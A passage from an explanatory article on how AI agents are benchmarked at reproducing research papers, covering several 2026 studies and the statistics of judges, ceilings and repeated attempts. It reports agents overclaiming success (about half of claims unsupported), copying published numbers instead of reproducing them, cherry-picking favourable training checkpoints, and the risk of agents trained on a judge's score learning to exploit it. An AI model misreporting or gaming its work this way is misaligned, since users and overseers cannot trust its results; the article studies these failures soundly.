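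Wu and colleagues tested ten models on 93 tasks, 71 of which no model solved. On average, agents earned 63% of the credit for setting up an experiment and 62% for running it, but only 43% for producing evidence that supported the paper's claim. In one task on a device that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra's program worked but did not reproduce the finding, earning full credit for running the simulations and only 42% for validating the result.

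Even the 14% only approximates a full-reproduction rate, which depends solely on whether the agent recovers the target result. An attempt can score above 90% while missing an item worth 8%. It can also recover the right curve but score below 90% because it did not save a record showing that the simulation had settled on a stable answer. Still, the 14% is more comparable than the 59% to RECLAIM's 15%, which is the share of papers reproduced.

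The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models tested. It did not come first, and automatic checks covered items such as units and numerical tolerances, so any bias towards its own work was probably limited. The subject matter is a larger problem for forecasters, because most of the tasks test whether an agent can run physics and chemistry software, which AI companies rarely need for training better models.

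### Training an agent to score well

So far, these scores have come from agents not known to have been trained on the test's own grading. Falck and colleagues changed this in August 2026 by using a rubric score as the reward in training. In their task set, Replica, an agent recreates a hidden figure from one of 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. The agent has 60 minutes and one-seventh of a GPU for each figure, so it often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim.

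A language model writes the rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. The rubric covers five things:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it acted honestly

The judge, Codex with GPT-5.5, then has ten minutes to inspect the agent's work and can rerun the code. It scores each part from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. An agent could therefore earn a good score for an experiment far smaller than the one in the paper. PaperBench's rubrics would not reward such an experiment in the same way.

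The trained agent, Faraday, is built on a fairly small open model with 27 billion parameters. It plans the work and gives the coding to Codex. Training ran for hundreds of steps. In each step, Faraday attempted ten tasks eight times each, and the training method strengthened behaviour that earned higher scores.

Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks it had trained on. On the 68 held-out tasks, which come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, it beat both on 60%. Its average score there was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

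Some of this improvement looks like better science. In one task, the figure shows a neural network that has learned to produce regular pulses. When the first training runs failed, Codex, working for Faraday, tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. When Codex worked alone, it pushed the network towards the right answer from the start and then picked the point in training where the result looked best. A grader who saw only the finished figures might have missed the difference.

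Training an agent on a score makes the score harder to trust. If a judge sometimes gives too much credit for confident write-ups or tidy code, its mistakes add some noise to an ordinary test. But an agent trained on that judge's scores over thousands of attempts can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, and its score then rises faster than the quality of its reproductions.

As precautions, Falck and colleagues hid the rubrics from Faraday, averaged three gradings per attempt in training, and tested it on new papers from different fields. Its advantage held on the new papers, so it is not limited to the tasks Faraday practised. However, the same judge graded both sets of papers, so the results cannot rule out that Faraday learned the judge's preferences.

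As a separate check, the researchers compared the judge's rankings of attempts at the same task with those of twenty people who had PhDs or were working towards them. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, two rankers put a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the same order.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
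|---|---|---|
| Judge with itself, on a second grading | 0.66 | 83% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Judge with people | 0.19 | 60% |

The judge was consistent but agreed with people only a little more often than a coin toss would. The researchers had picked tasks on which this judge disagreed with a simpler one, so agreement on ordinary tasks may well be higher. The experts also disagreed with each other about a third of the time, which limits how well any judge could do.

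In a second study, people compared the agents' attempts in 41 cases where the judge had given Faraday a large lead. They preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals in 29 of them (71%), where chance would give about a third. People therefore usually agreed with the judge when it scored Faraday far ahead. But the study left out tasks where the judge scored Faraday behind or only slightly ahead, so it can't show that people would prefer Faraday overall. Falck and colleagues say that testing this would require people to compare the agents on a larger, random set of tasks.

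## What agents achieve on papers nobody has checked first

In many benchmarks, someone has checked the papers before any agent sees them. Wu and colleagues had an expert solve every PaperBenchX task, and the creators of CORE-Bench did something similar for reruns. According to *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, they chose papers from Code Ocean, a website for sharing runnable research code, because those papers were likely to be reproducible. They then reproduced 90 by hand. Salunkhe and colleagues add that they left out the rest because they saw no need to include irreproducible papers.

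Checking that papers can be reproduced before adding them to a benchmark rules out the paper as the cause of an agent's failure, but it also makes the score a poor guide to how the agent would do on unchecked conference papers. An agent that succeeds with 70% of reproducible papers would score 70% on a checked set, but only 42% on a set where 60% of the papers can be reproduced.

In 2026, three projects tested agents on papers that nobody had checked first: RECLAIM, an open challenge on papers from the ICML conference, and an audit by a group called SAI of that conference's most prominent papers. Their results are closer to what a user would experience than results on checked papers, but each failure could be due to a flaw in the paper, a mistake by the agent or too small a budget.

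### One result from each of 100 papers

RECLAIM, published by Salunkhe and colleagues in September 2026, sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025. An AI classifier worked out what was released with each paper and could fully verify its answer for 687. It sorted most of those 687 into three tiers.

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent must do | Share of the 687 papers | Papers in the benchmark |
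|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 33% | 34 |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 44% | 33 |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Write the method from the paper | 13% | 33 |

The other 10% either had no experiments or relied on materials that outsiders could not freely get.

People then checked the classifier's work on a pool of 200 papers. They replaced any paper whose files they could not open or that needed a paid service, such as a commercial language model. They confirmed that the files existed but did not test whether the files produced the published result. The 100 papers are therefore not a random sample of the conference, but nobody had shown in advance that they were reproducible.

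Each paper has one fixed target, the experiment that takes the fewest resources to run and still supports the paper's central claim. For a paper on adapting a model that links images and text, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite photographs. A single target makes the test easier to pass. Few papers would qualify for a test that required every result, given how rarely Iversen and colleagues found complete code for papers from the same conference.

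Agents knew the target number but had to work out from the paper which settings produced it. They had 8, 32 or 96 hours on one high-end GPU, depending on the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the estimate of computing time behind this limit directly from the paper in only 20 of the 100 cases.

Four models each attempted every paper once, using the same simple scaffold. Three were open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7), and the fourth was Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the results do not show what the strongest agents could do. Those agents may do much better, since GPT-6 Astra completed nearly twice as many PaperBenchX tasks as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

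Agents could see the target number, so the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had to determine where their results came from. It scored each attempt from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a reproduction and a number copied from the paper receiving zero. The judge could recalculate results from saved files, but it did not repeat the experiments.

Three people also graded the 396 attempts that got started, one person per attempt, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's F1 score against the human grades was 0.82 on whether an attempt was a reproduction. If the people passed about as many attempts as the judge did, they also passed roughly 60 of the judge's 73.

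### 41%, 27% and 15%

Those 73 passes are 18% of the 400 attempts. The published headline figures are higher because they give the best agent in each tier.

| Tier | Best agent | Papers reproduced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 26–58% |
| Retrain | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) | 15–44% |
| Reimplement | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) | 7–31% |

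DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced four of the Reimplement papers, for a total of 27 out of 100. The three tiers are the same size in the benchmark but not at the conference. Weighting its three rates by the tiers' shares of the 687 papers gives an estimate for a typical NeurIPS paper with usable materials:

(0.33 × 41% + 0.44 × 27% + 0.13 × 12%) / 0.90 ≈ 30%

This applies only to papers whose main claim can be tested within 96 GPU-hours.

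Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V4-Flash does far better when it can run the authors' code than when it has to rebuild the method. The drop from 41% to 12% is unlikely to be due to chance, though the drop from 41% to 27% could be. But the tiers contain different papers, and papers without code may be harder for other reasons. Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of missing code better by deleting functions from the code of the same four papers. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would inflate the rates in the Run and Retrain tiers.

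The agents differed more in how often they at least partly reproduced a paper than in how often they fully reproduced one. In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark 1.2 scored at least 6, the threshold for a partial reproduction, on 23 of 33 papers, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so on nine. Full reproduction rates in that tier ranged from 15% to 27%.

### Most of the budget went unused

Failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU-hours on average. All 400 attempts together used 18% (1,888 of 10,208 hours), a lower figure because agents used the smallest share of the largest budgets. On the 12 papers with 96 GPU-hours each, agents used about 6% of the hours and succeeded in one of 48 attempts.

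Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that the expensive papers are also more complicated, since they often require a full training run, while many cheaper ones only require testing a trained model. If so, a larger budget would be a sign that a paper is harder, not the reason agents failed.

Agents stop early on other long tasks too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild whole programs by observing how they behave. In 97.4% of attempts, agents submitted their work before they had read and written half the text they were allowed. Tighter limits can cause failures, though. NatureBench, a test based on papers from the *Nature* journals, gave agents four hours per task, and its creators attributed 24.4% of failures to a lack of time or budget.

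Because agents used so little computing time, the attempts were cheap. They cost $12.21 each on average, or $66 for every confirmed reproduction.

### The mistakes agents made

Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read the record of each attempt and label its main outcome. The last column below illustrates the labels with the bird paper.

| Outcome | Attempts | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
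| Reproduced the result | 72 | The lottery reaches 91.2% |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the tolerance | 76 | The lottery reaches only 89.0% |
| Wrote the method without checking it against the paper | 63 | The agent never tests its lottery code against any published number |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 | It trains on 10 species instead of 40 |
| Measured the wrong released file | 38 | It tests the weights from ordinary training |
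| Failed before producing any number | 31 | Training crashes, and the agent gives up |
| Could not install the software | 24 | The authors' code needs a package that won't install |
| Never started an experiment | 13 | It spends the whole attempt reading and planning |
| Copied a number from the authors' files | 9 | It finds 91.4% in a results file and reports it |
| No label | 28 | – |

One of the 73 confirmed reproductions is labelled as a wrong file, which is why the first row has 72.

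The 76 attempts that missed the tolerance are the hardest to interpret. No human attempted the RECLAIM tasks, so readers cannot tell whether a miss came from an agent's mistake, a faulty paper or an unlucky seed.

The agents are more clearly to blame for the 63 unchecked methods. In 38 of these cases the authors had released no code, so the agent could check its program only against the paper. Papers often contain intermediate numbers that could reveal a bug early. With the bird paper, for example, an agent could confirm in minutes that the photographs mislabelled in the first pass make up about 18% of the second, which might save days of training. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method made this kind of check before spending much of their budget.

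Even mistakes that look like the agent's can be caused by the paper or the computer. Agents measured the wrong file 38 times, but for seven papers the authors' released settings differed from those in the text. MiniMax-M2.7 had 11 of the 24 installation failures, several of them because a software package had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same problem on one paper and built the package from source code. On another, it substituted its own untested version, and the judge disqualified the result.

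Some of these mistakes may become rarer as models improve. The two strongest agents skipped the check against the paper less often than the two weakest, but they measured the wrong file just as often.

Agents ran the program that the authors had provided for the experiment in 58 of the 73 confirmed reproductions (79%), compared with 160 of 299 labelled failures (54%). Some of this gap comes from the Reimplement tier, where there was no such program and most attempts failed.

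### Claims of success that did not hold up

The four agents ended each attempt by reporting whether they had reproduced the result. Together they claimed success 128 times, but the judge confirmed only 73 reproductions.

The agents claimed 128 successes and the judge confirmed 73, but the difference of 55 understates the number of unsupported claims, because agents sometimes succeeded without claiming to. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, claimed 19 successes, and the judge confirmed 27. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the judge confirmed ten, so at least 33 of its claims were unsupported. The other two agents together claimed 66 and the judge confirmed 36, so at least 30 of theirs were unsupported. In total, at least 63 of the 128 claims, or about half, were unsupported.

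Based on the agents' own reports, the success rate would be 32% instead of 18%. The agents would also be ranked incorrectly. MiniMax-M2.7, which had the lowest average score, would appear to have reproduced more than twice as many papers as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest.

The counts don't show why agents overclaimed. An agent that got 89.0% on the bird paper and honestly thought that was close enough would have made an unsupported claim, and so would one that copied 91.4% from a results file and reproduced nothing.

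### A public challenge on 2,226 papers

RECLAIM tested a fixed set of agents on a small number of papers. The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge covered far more papers, with much less control over who attempted them and how. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran it with alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Participants chose an accepted paper, used a coding agent to try to reproduce it, and published a logbook of the experiments and results.

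That August, Abubakar Abid, one of the organisers, reported in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants had produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Those papers are 35% of the 6,352 that ICML accepted, according to the total in *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* by 陈 (2026). An automated judge gave a verdict on each claim in the logbooks.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
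|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | About 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

These groups overlap. A paper with one verified claim and one falsified claim counts in both the first row and the third.

The 12% is not the agents' success rate, because participants could pick papers that looked easy, cheap or suspicious, use any agent, and help it as much as they liked. It is also not the share of the papers that are reproducible, because some results were inconclusive. Abid attributes many of these to missing materials and to experiments that were too small to settle the question.

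### How the scoring worked

Under the rules published by Hugging Face (2026), a logbook earned two points for each claim it fully reproduced or fully falsified, one point for each *toy-scale* reproduction, and none for anything else. The maximum for a paper with five claims was ten points.

"Toy" meant that the participant had reduced the size or scope of the experiment, for example by using part of the data, a simpler task or a much weaker model. Participants could replace a commercial language model with a similar open one and still earn full points if the model was not the paper's own contribution and they documented the change. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for the agents, allowed a toy experiment only when the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and told agents to label it clearly.

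Many participants could afford little else. Hugging Face gave $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined and applied. At the rate Salunkhe and colleagues used, $2 per GPU-hour, this buys ten GPU-hours, barely more than RECLAIM's smallest budget for a single experiment.

Some toy experiments had almost nothing to do with the paper. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant called JIghomena took on a paper about running language models on long texts. JIghomena had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, answer ten maths problems twice each, without using the paper's method. The model got 30% right, and JIghomena estimated in the logbook that the experiment was worth two toy-scale points. JIghomena used the same template for another paper and estimated four points.

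Those were the participant's own estimates, and the organisers had told the judge not to trust such self-assessments, according to Salunkhe and colleagues. The organisers checked the winners' results themselves before awarding prizes, but they could not have checked 6,816 logbooks as closely, so the published percentages depend mainly on the automated judge.

### Falsified claims, and falsifications that were wrong

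A falsification earned as many points as a reproduction, and there was a separate $500 prize for the best falsification. This gave participants a reason to report negative results, which researchers often leave unpublished. The scoring also rewarded participants for mistaking their own bugs for errors in the paper.

Abid describes several errors in papers that the organisers confirmed:

- A theorem about a method's robustness was flawed.
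- A claim had counterexamples that appeared only late, so short experiments missed them.
- The loss function in one paper's theory differed from the one in its code.
- Padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to the same length, had distorted an evaluation.

The late counterexamples are a reason to be cautious about toy-scale results, because a short experiment can appear to confirm a false claim. Some of the authors the organisers contacted agreed with the findings and began making corrections.

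The organisers re-checked every alleged falsification, and some turned out to be wrong. The 23% figure comes from the automated judging, so it may include falsifications that the organisers later overturned.

Even a fairly accurate judge could produce a figure like 23%, because a single adverse verdict is enough to put a paper in that group. There were about three logbooks per paper on average. Suppose that all the papers were sound, that three teams tested five claims in each, and that one verdict in 50 was a mistaken falsification. If the mistakes were independent, about 26% of the papers would still have at least one:

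1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

Some of the real papers did contain confirmed errors, but the calculation shows why 23% can't be read as the share of papers with false claims. The 51% is unreliable for a similar reason, since one mistaken verification is enough for a paper to count.

The 242 papers with conflicting results provide better evidence about the agents and the people using them. If two teams reach opposite conclusions about the same claim, at least one has probably made a mistake or run an experiment too small to settle the question. The 11% figure understates how often teams disagreed, because a paper with only one logbook could not have a conflict.

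### SAI's audit of the most prominent papers

ICML selected 168 of its 23,918 submissions for talks in 2026. In July, SAI tried to rerun the experiments in all of these "oral" papers. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, co-founded SAI. SAI's system downloads a paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments, and compares the results with each of the paper's claims.

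SAI found released code for 104 of the papers and completed 105 full reproduction attempts, a mismatch that 机器之心 does not explain. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. 机器之心 reports these counts out of 105, but 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports them out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims.

| Papers counted | More than 40% of claims reproduced | More than 80% of claims reproduced |
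|---|---|---|
| All 168 oral papers | 20% | 4.8% |
| 105 with a full attempt | 32% | 7.6% |
| 92 with at least five checkable claims | 37% | 8.7% |

程 also writes that 58 of the 92 papers could no longer be reproduced. But the 58 are all the papers other than the 34, so they include papers for which SAI reproduced up to 40% of the claims.

SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper, whatever minimum number of checkable claims it required a paper to have. The median rises to between 42% and 50% without the experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. Much of the shortfall therefore came from experiments that SAI did not complete. But some of those experiments may not have run because the papers' code was broken, so neither median measures the quality of the papers alone.

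SAI also estimated the cost of rerunning each paper in full at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900, but 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. RECLAIM's attempts cost about $12 each because they aimed at one small experiment and usually stopped early. The $20 credit in the ICML challenge would cover about 0.2% of SAI's median cost.

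程 describes the auditor as a research-review company. If it charges for reviews, it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary peer review misses problems. The audit also had no human comparison, and an experienced engineer with the same code and budget might have confirmed many more of the claims.

Some of SAI's findings do not depend on how capable its agents were. Four papers relied on models that their owners have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. Another paper presented training only 0.77% of a model's parameters as a major advantage of its method, but the figure in the released version was 6.31%, about eight times as much. One more paper included a table of reliability scores produced by a judge model, but its released code contained neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores.

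## How to compare an agent's score with the human record

Without human attempts at RECLAIM's tasks, a comparison has to use a human figure from another study, such as Raff's 63.5%. The best agent's 15% on papers without code is 24% of that figure. Whether this means the agent is about a quarter as good as a human expert depends on what goes into each rate.

### A model of a benchmark score

Let *c* be the ceiling and *a* the share of the reproducible tasks that the agent completes. The agent's true success rate, *p*, is then:

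*p* = *c* × *a*

The published rate can differ from *p* because judges make mistakes. If the judge passes a share *s* of the genuine reproductions and a share *f* of the failed attempts, the observed rate *q* is:

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a benchmark has 100 papers, 60 of them reproducible, and an agent reproduces 40% of those 60, or 24 papers. A judge that passes 90% of successful reproductions (*s*) and 5% of failed ones (*f*) would pass about 22 of the 24 and about 4 of the other 76. The published score would be about 25%, close to the true 24%, because the judge's wrong rejections and wrong passes nearly cancel.

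The human success rate has the same form, *h* = *c* × *b*, where *b* is the share of the reproducible tasks that people complete. Since *b* can't be more than 100%, *h* can't be more than the ceiling, *c*. The human rate is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling, and a more skilled person, or the same person with another month, might reproduce more. The human rate could exceed the ceiling only if the criterion for success were so loose that it counted failures as successes.

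If people and agents attempt the same tasks under the same criterion, the ceiling cancels:

*p* / *h* = (*c* × *a*) / (*c* × *b*) = *a* / *b*

The ratio then compares the agent with the people even if nobody knows the ceiling. It doesn't show how close the agent is to perfect. Since *h* is at most *c*, the ratio is only an upper limit on *a*. If the tasks differ, each rate has its own ceiling, and the ratio reflects differences in both skill and papers.

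Pooling attempts gives a better lower bound on the ceiling, because any task that someone has completed must be possible. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 32 tasks (82%) with each of two scaffolds. The two sets of results differed on 12 tasks, so the model failed only one task with both scaffolds. That task was completed with a third scaffold, so the ceiling was 100%.

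Even a careful check by people, like the one behind CORE-Bench, may not reveal the highest achievable score. When agents approached a perfect score on the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench's hardest version, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors, including wrong answer keys and tasks that nobody could solve. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer already in one of the supplied files. The errors lowered agents' scores and the shortcuts could raise them, but neither was easy to notice while agents were still failing for simpler reasons.

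### Why 24% is not a measure of skill

The 15% comes from only five successes on 33 papers, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 31%. Dividing both ends by Raff's 63.5% success rate gives a range of 10% to 49%, so the agent may succeed anywhere from about a tenth to half as often as Raff did.

The 15% is also the score of the best of four agents. Together, the four succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts on these papers, or 10%. If every agent had a true rate of 10% and their results were independent, the highest scorer would still average about five successes out of 33, or 15%. The best agent's true rate could therefore be 10%.

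More papers would narrow the interval but would not make the two studies comparable.

| | Raff | RECLAIM, papers without code | Effect on the 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1984 to 2017, many of them standard methods | NeurIPS 2025, authors released no code | Probably too low |
| Computing | Mostly a desktop computer | Up to 96 GPU-hours | Unclear |
| Criterion | 75% of a paper's claims, with looser fallbacks | One chosen result within a tolerance | Unclear |
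| Time | Up to four and a half years | One attempt of at most 300 rounds | Too low |
| Help | Some authors replied to questions | None | Too low |
| Who is counted | One person | The best of four agents | Too high |

The most important difference between the two studies is that they used different papers, which changes the highest achievable score. Nobody knows that score for either study, but three pairs of invented values show how much the comparison depends on it.

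| Ceiling for Raff's papers | Ceiling for RECLAIM's papers | Raff's share of what was possible | Agent's share of what was possible | Agent relative to Raff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 79% | 38% | 48% |
| 70% | 70% | 91% | 22% | 24% |
| 65% | 90% | 98% | 17% | 17% |

All three rows fit the published rates exactly. The 24% figure is right only if the two ceilings are equal, and even then it compares an agent's single attempt with years of a person's work.

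### Unequal numbers of attempts

Suppose a person and an agent are equally good at reproducing the bird paper, and each attempt by either is equally likely to score 20%, 30% or 40%. The average score is 30%. If the person makes three attempts and reports the best one, the chance that it scores 40% is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. The best of three scores 36.7% on average, so the person appears almost seven points better than the agent if the agent's score is an average of its attempts.

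PaperBench compares people's best of three attempts, 41.4%, with o1's average, 26.6%, which inflates people's lead. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three exceeds the average by about 0.85 standard deviations. If attempts at the same paper had a standard deviation of 8 points, a typical attempt would have scored about 35%, and nearly half of people's lead would disappear. The real correction could be smaller, because the researchers picked the best attempt after a week, before the work was finished.

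When the results are pass or fail, the ceiling limits what extra attempts can achieve. If every attempt at a reproducible paper has the same chance *a* of success, the share of papers reproduced at least once in *k* attempts is:

*c* × (1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ)

If at most 50% of the papers can be reproduced (the ceiling) and each attempt at one of those has a 30% chance of success (*a*), an agent reproduces 15% of all the papers in one attempt, 33% in three and 49% in ten. Someone who mistook the ten-attempt figure for a one-attempt score would think the agent was about three times as good as it is.

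Repeated attempts can also provide an estimate of the ceiling. In this example, two attempts reproduce 25.5% of the papers, which is 1.7 times the single-attempt rate. Under the formula, this ratio equals 2 − *a*, so *a* is 30% and the ceiling is 15%/30%, or 50%. The method underestimates the ceiling if some papers are possible but very hard, because two failures on a hard paper look the same as two failures on an impossible one. RECLAIM can't support even this rough estimate, since each agent attempted each paper once.

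### How a judge inflates a low success rate

When most attempts fail, even a judge that is right 90% of the time will pass many failed attempts. The table assumes that the judge passes 90% of genuine reproductions and 10% of failures.

| True success rate | Genuine passes | Mistaken passes | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 15% | 13.5% | 8.5% | 22% |
| 60% | 54% | 4% | 58% |

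The same judge nearly triples the lowest rate and slightly lowers the highest. Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For a published rate of 15% and *s* = 90%, the true rate is about 12% if *f* is 5% and about 6% if *f* is 10%. The correction therefore requires an accurate estimate of *f*, and measuring *f* requires people to grade many failed attempts.

*f* cannot be calculated from F1, the usual measure of a judge's accuracy. In RECLAIM, the judge passed 73 attempts and had an F1 score of 0.82 against three human graders. F1 is twice the number of attempts that both the judge and the graders passed, divided by the judge's passes plus the graders' passes. With these figures, the graders could have passed anywhere from about 51 attempts, if the judge was too lenient, to 105, if it was too strict. Their success rate for the 396 graded attempts would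 then be between 13% and 27%, compared with the judge's 18%.

If people and the judge passed equal numbers, about 13 of the judge's 73 passes were mistakes, and *f* was about 4%. At that rate, roughly one of the five successes counted in the 15% would be a mistaken pass. The human grades may contain errors too, because Salunkhe and colleagues had only one person grade each attempt.

### How the time limit changes who is ahead

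The clearest evidence on time limits comes from research engineering, which is related to reproducing papers. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has seven open-ended machine learning tasks and reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The tasks reward the best solution rather than a match to a published result. Experts scored above zero in 82% of attempts and equalled or beat the researchers' own strong solutions in 24%.

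For each time budget, the researchers compared the best of several attempts by people with the best of several attempts by agents.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Agents did far better than experts with a two-hour budget but far worse with 32 hours, so testing only one budget would have been misleading. The 32 hours are split across separate attempts, which for people means taking the best of four eight-hour sessions. Some of the experts' gain therefore comes from choosing the best of several people's work, and the result does not show what one expert would do with 32 hours.

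The agents in these comparisons ran on models from 2024, so their scores are out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro beat the Gemini 2.5 models on RE-Bench, especially on two of the tasks. Its overall score was still well below the level at which Google would suspect a dangerous ability to automate AI research. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi writes that Google saw further gains in machine learning research with its next model but judged the model too inconsistent. An inconsistent agent can score much better when only its best attempt counts than when its attempts are averaged.

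METR, an organisation that tests AI models, now describes a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), one of its researchers made forecasts for software engineering in January 2026 and found them much too conservative a month later. The point at which people overtake agents has probably moved well past eight hours for this kind of work. The original human attempts ended at eight hours, so they can't show where that point is now.

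A comparison can also measure time. Nadgir and colleagues randomly assigned five people to rerun 20 machine learning and social science papers, sometimes with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex) and sometimes without any generative AI. Each paper had at least one session of each kind. The 25 sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long as the 25 with one. Five sessions hit the three-hour limit, all of them without an agent. Because the limit cut those sessions short, the true difference is probably larger.

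In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it. But the study could not test whether the results were correct, because there were no verified answers to compare them with. The five participants also co-wrote the study, so their speed may not be typical.

### Papers that people had already reproduced

Two social science studies from 2026 come close to establishing the ceiling in advance. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) collected 221 tasks from 54 papers and gave agents the original code and data. The team ran the code by hand three times and kept only results that were identical each time, except for ten deliberately impossible tasks with missing data or code.

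Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. Since a perfect agent could have scored 100%, these rates are direct estimates of *a*, and the agents caused nearly all the failures. If a paper counts only when all its tasks are right, the rates fall to 78.0% and 35.8%.

Even when the ceiling is known, *a* depends on the tasks as well as the model. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 97% of the tasks in the corrected CORE-Bench, where the code comes from Code Ocean, which requires authors to package it in a standard form. The social science files were often missing packages or used file paths that worked only on the author's computer, and Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of those tasks.

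The ten impossible tasks tested whether an agent can recognise that a result can't be reproduced, which a benchmark of sound papers can't test. Without the paper, Claude Code recognised all of them as impossible. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave it the paper, it recognised only 63%, because it sometimes copied the published number instead of reporting that the data were missing. An agent that did this on papers nobody had checked would report reproductions it hadn't achieved.

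The other study, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), had agents write new code for 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers, had classified as reproducible. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but not the code or results. They had to fill in blank copies of the papers' tables, and a program compared each number with the original, so no judge had to decide what counted as a match.

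Most of the important numbers were regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one variable is related to another. The agents' apparent success depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Best result by any agent |
|---|---|
| Coefficient has the same sign as the original | 91% of coefficients |
| Coefficient is within 1.96 of the original standard errors | Over 80% of coefficients |
| Paper's average grade is A or B | 63% of papers |
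| Paper's average grade is A | About a fifth of papers |

A grade of A meant that a number was within 2% of the original, and a B meant that it was within 20%. Guessing that every coefficient was positive would have matched 68% of the signs, so the 91% sign agreement is less impressive than it looks. That figure also excludes coefficients that the agent never produced. The agent with the highest sign agreement produced 86% of the coefficients, so counting the missing ones as failures would lower its rate to about 78%.

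The highest score an agent could achieve in this study is uncertain, even though the results were considered reproducible. People had confirmed them by running the original code, but the agents had to reimplement the work from text that left out details. For example, one paper did not say which value in its dataset stood for Democrats. One agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. If both values were equally plausible, even a perfect reproducer would get that table right only half the time.

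Kohler and colleagues used a language model to trace errors. Its most common diagnosis was a mismatch between a paper and its code, but a human check supported only 33 of 49 diagnoses. The agents' results also varied from run to run. When two of the agents repeated 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

Human attempts at the same question can vary too. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares agents' estimates with those of 20 human teams working on the question behind a 2014 paper by Brady and Finnigan. For four survey items, on jobs, unemployment, income differences and old age, the spread of agents' estimates was mostly indistinguishable from that of the teams, but the agents differed clearly from people on a scale that combined several items. The agents usually reached the 2014 paper's broad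 conclusions but recovered its exact estimates only when they had its code.

### Models that have already seen the answer

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test or its answers. For reproduction, the most helpful leak is a paper's original code, because a model that remembers it in effect has materials the benchmark was designed to withhold. Suppose an agent can reproduce 30% of unfamiliar papers and remembers enough to reproduce a fifth of the benchmark's papers. It would score 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%, and a reader would overestimate its success rate on new papers by almost half.

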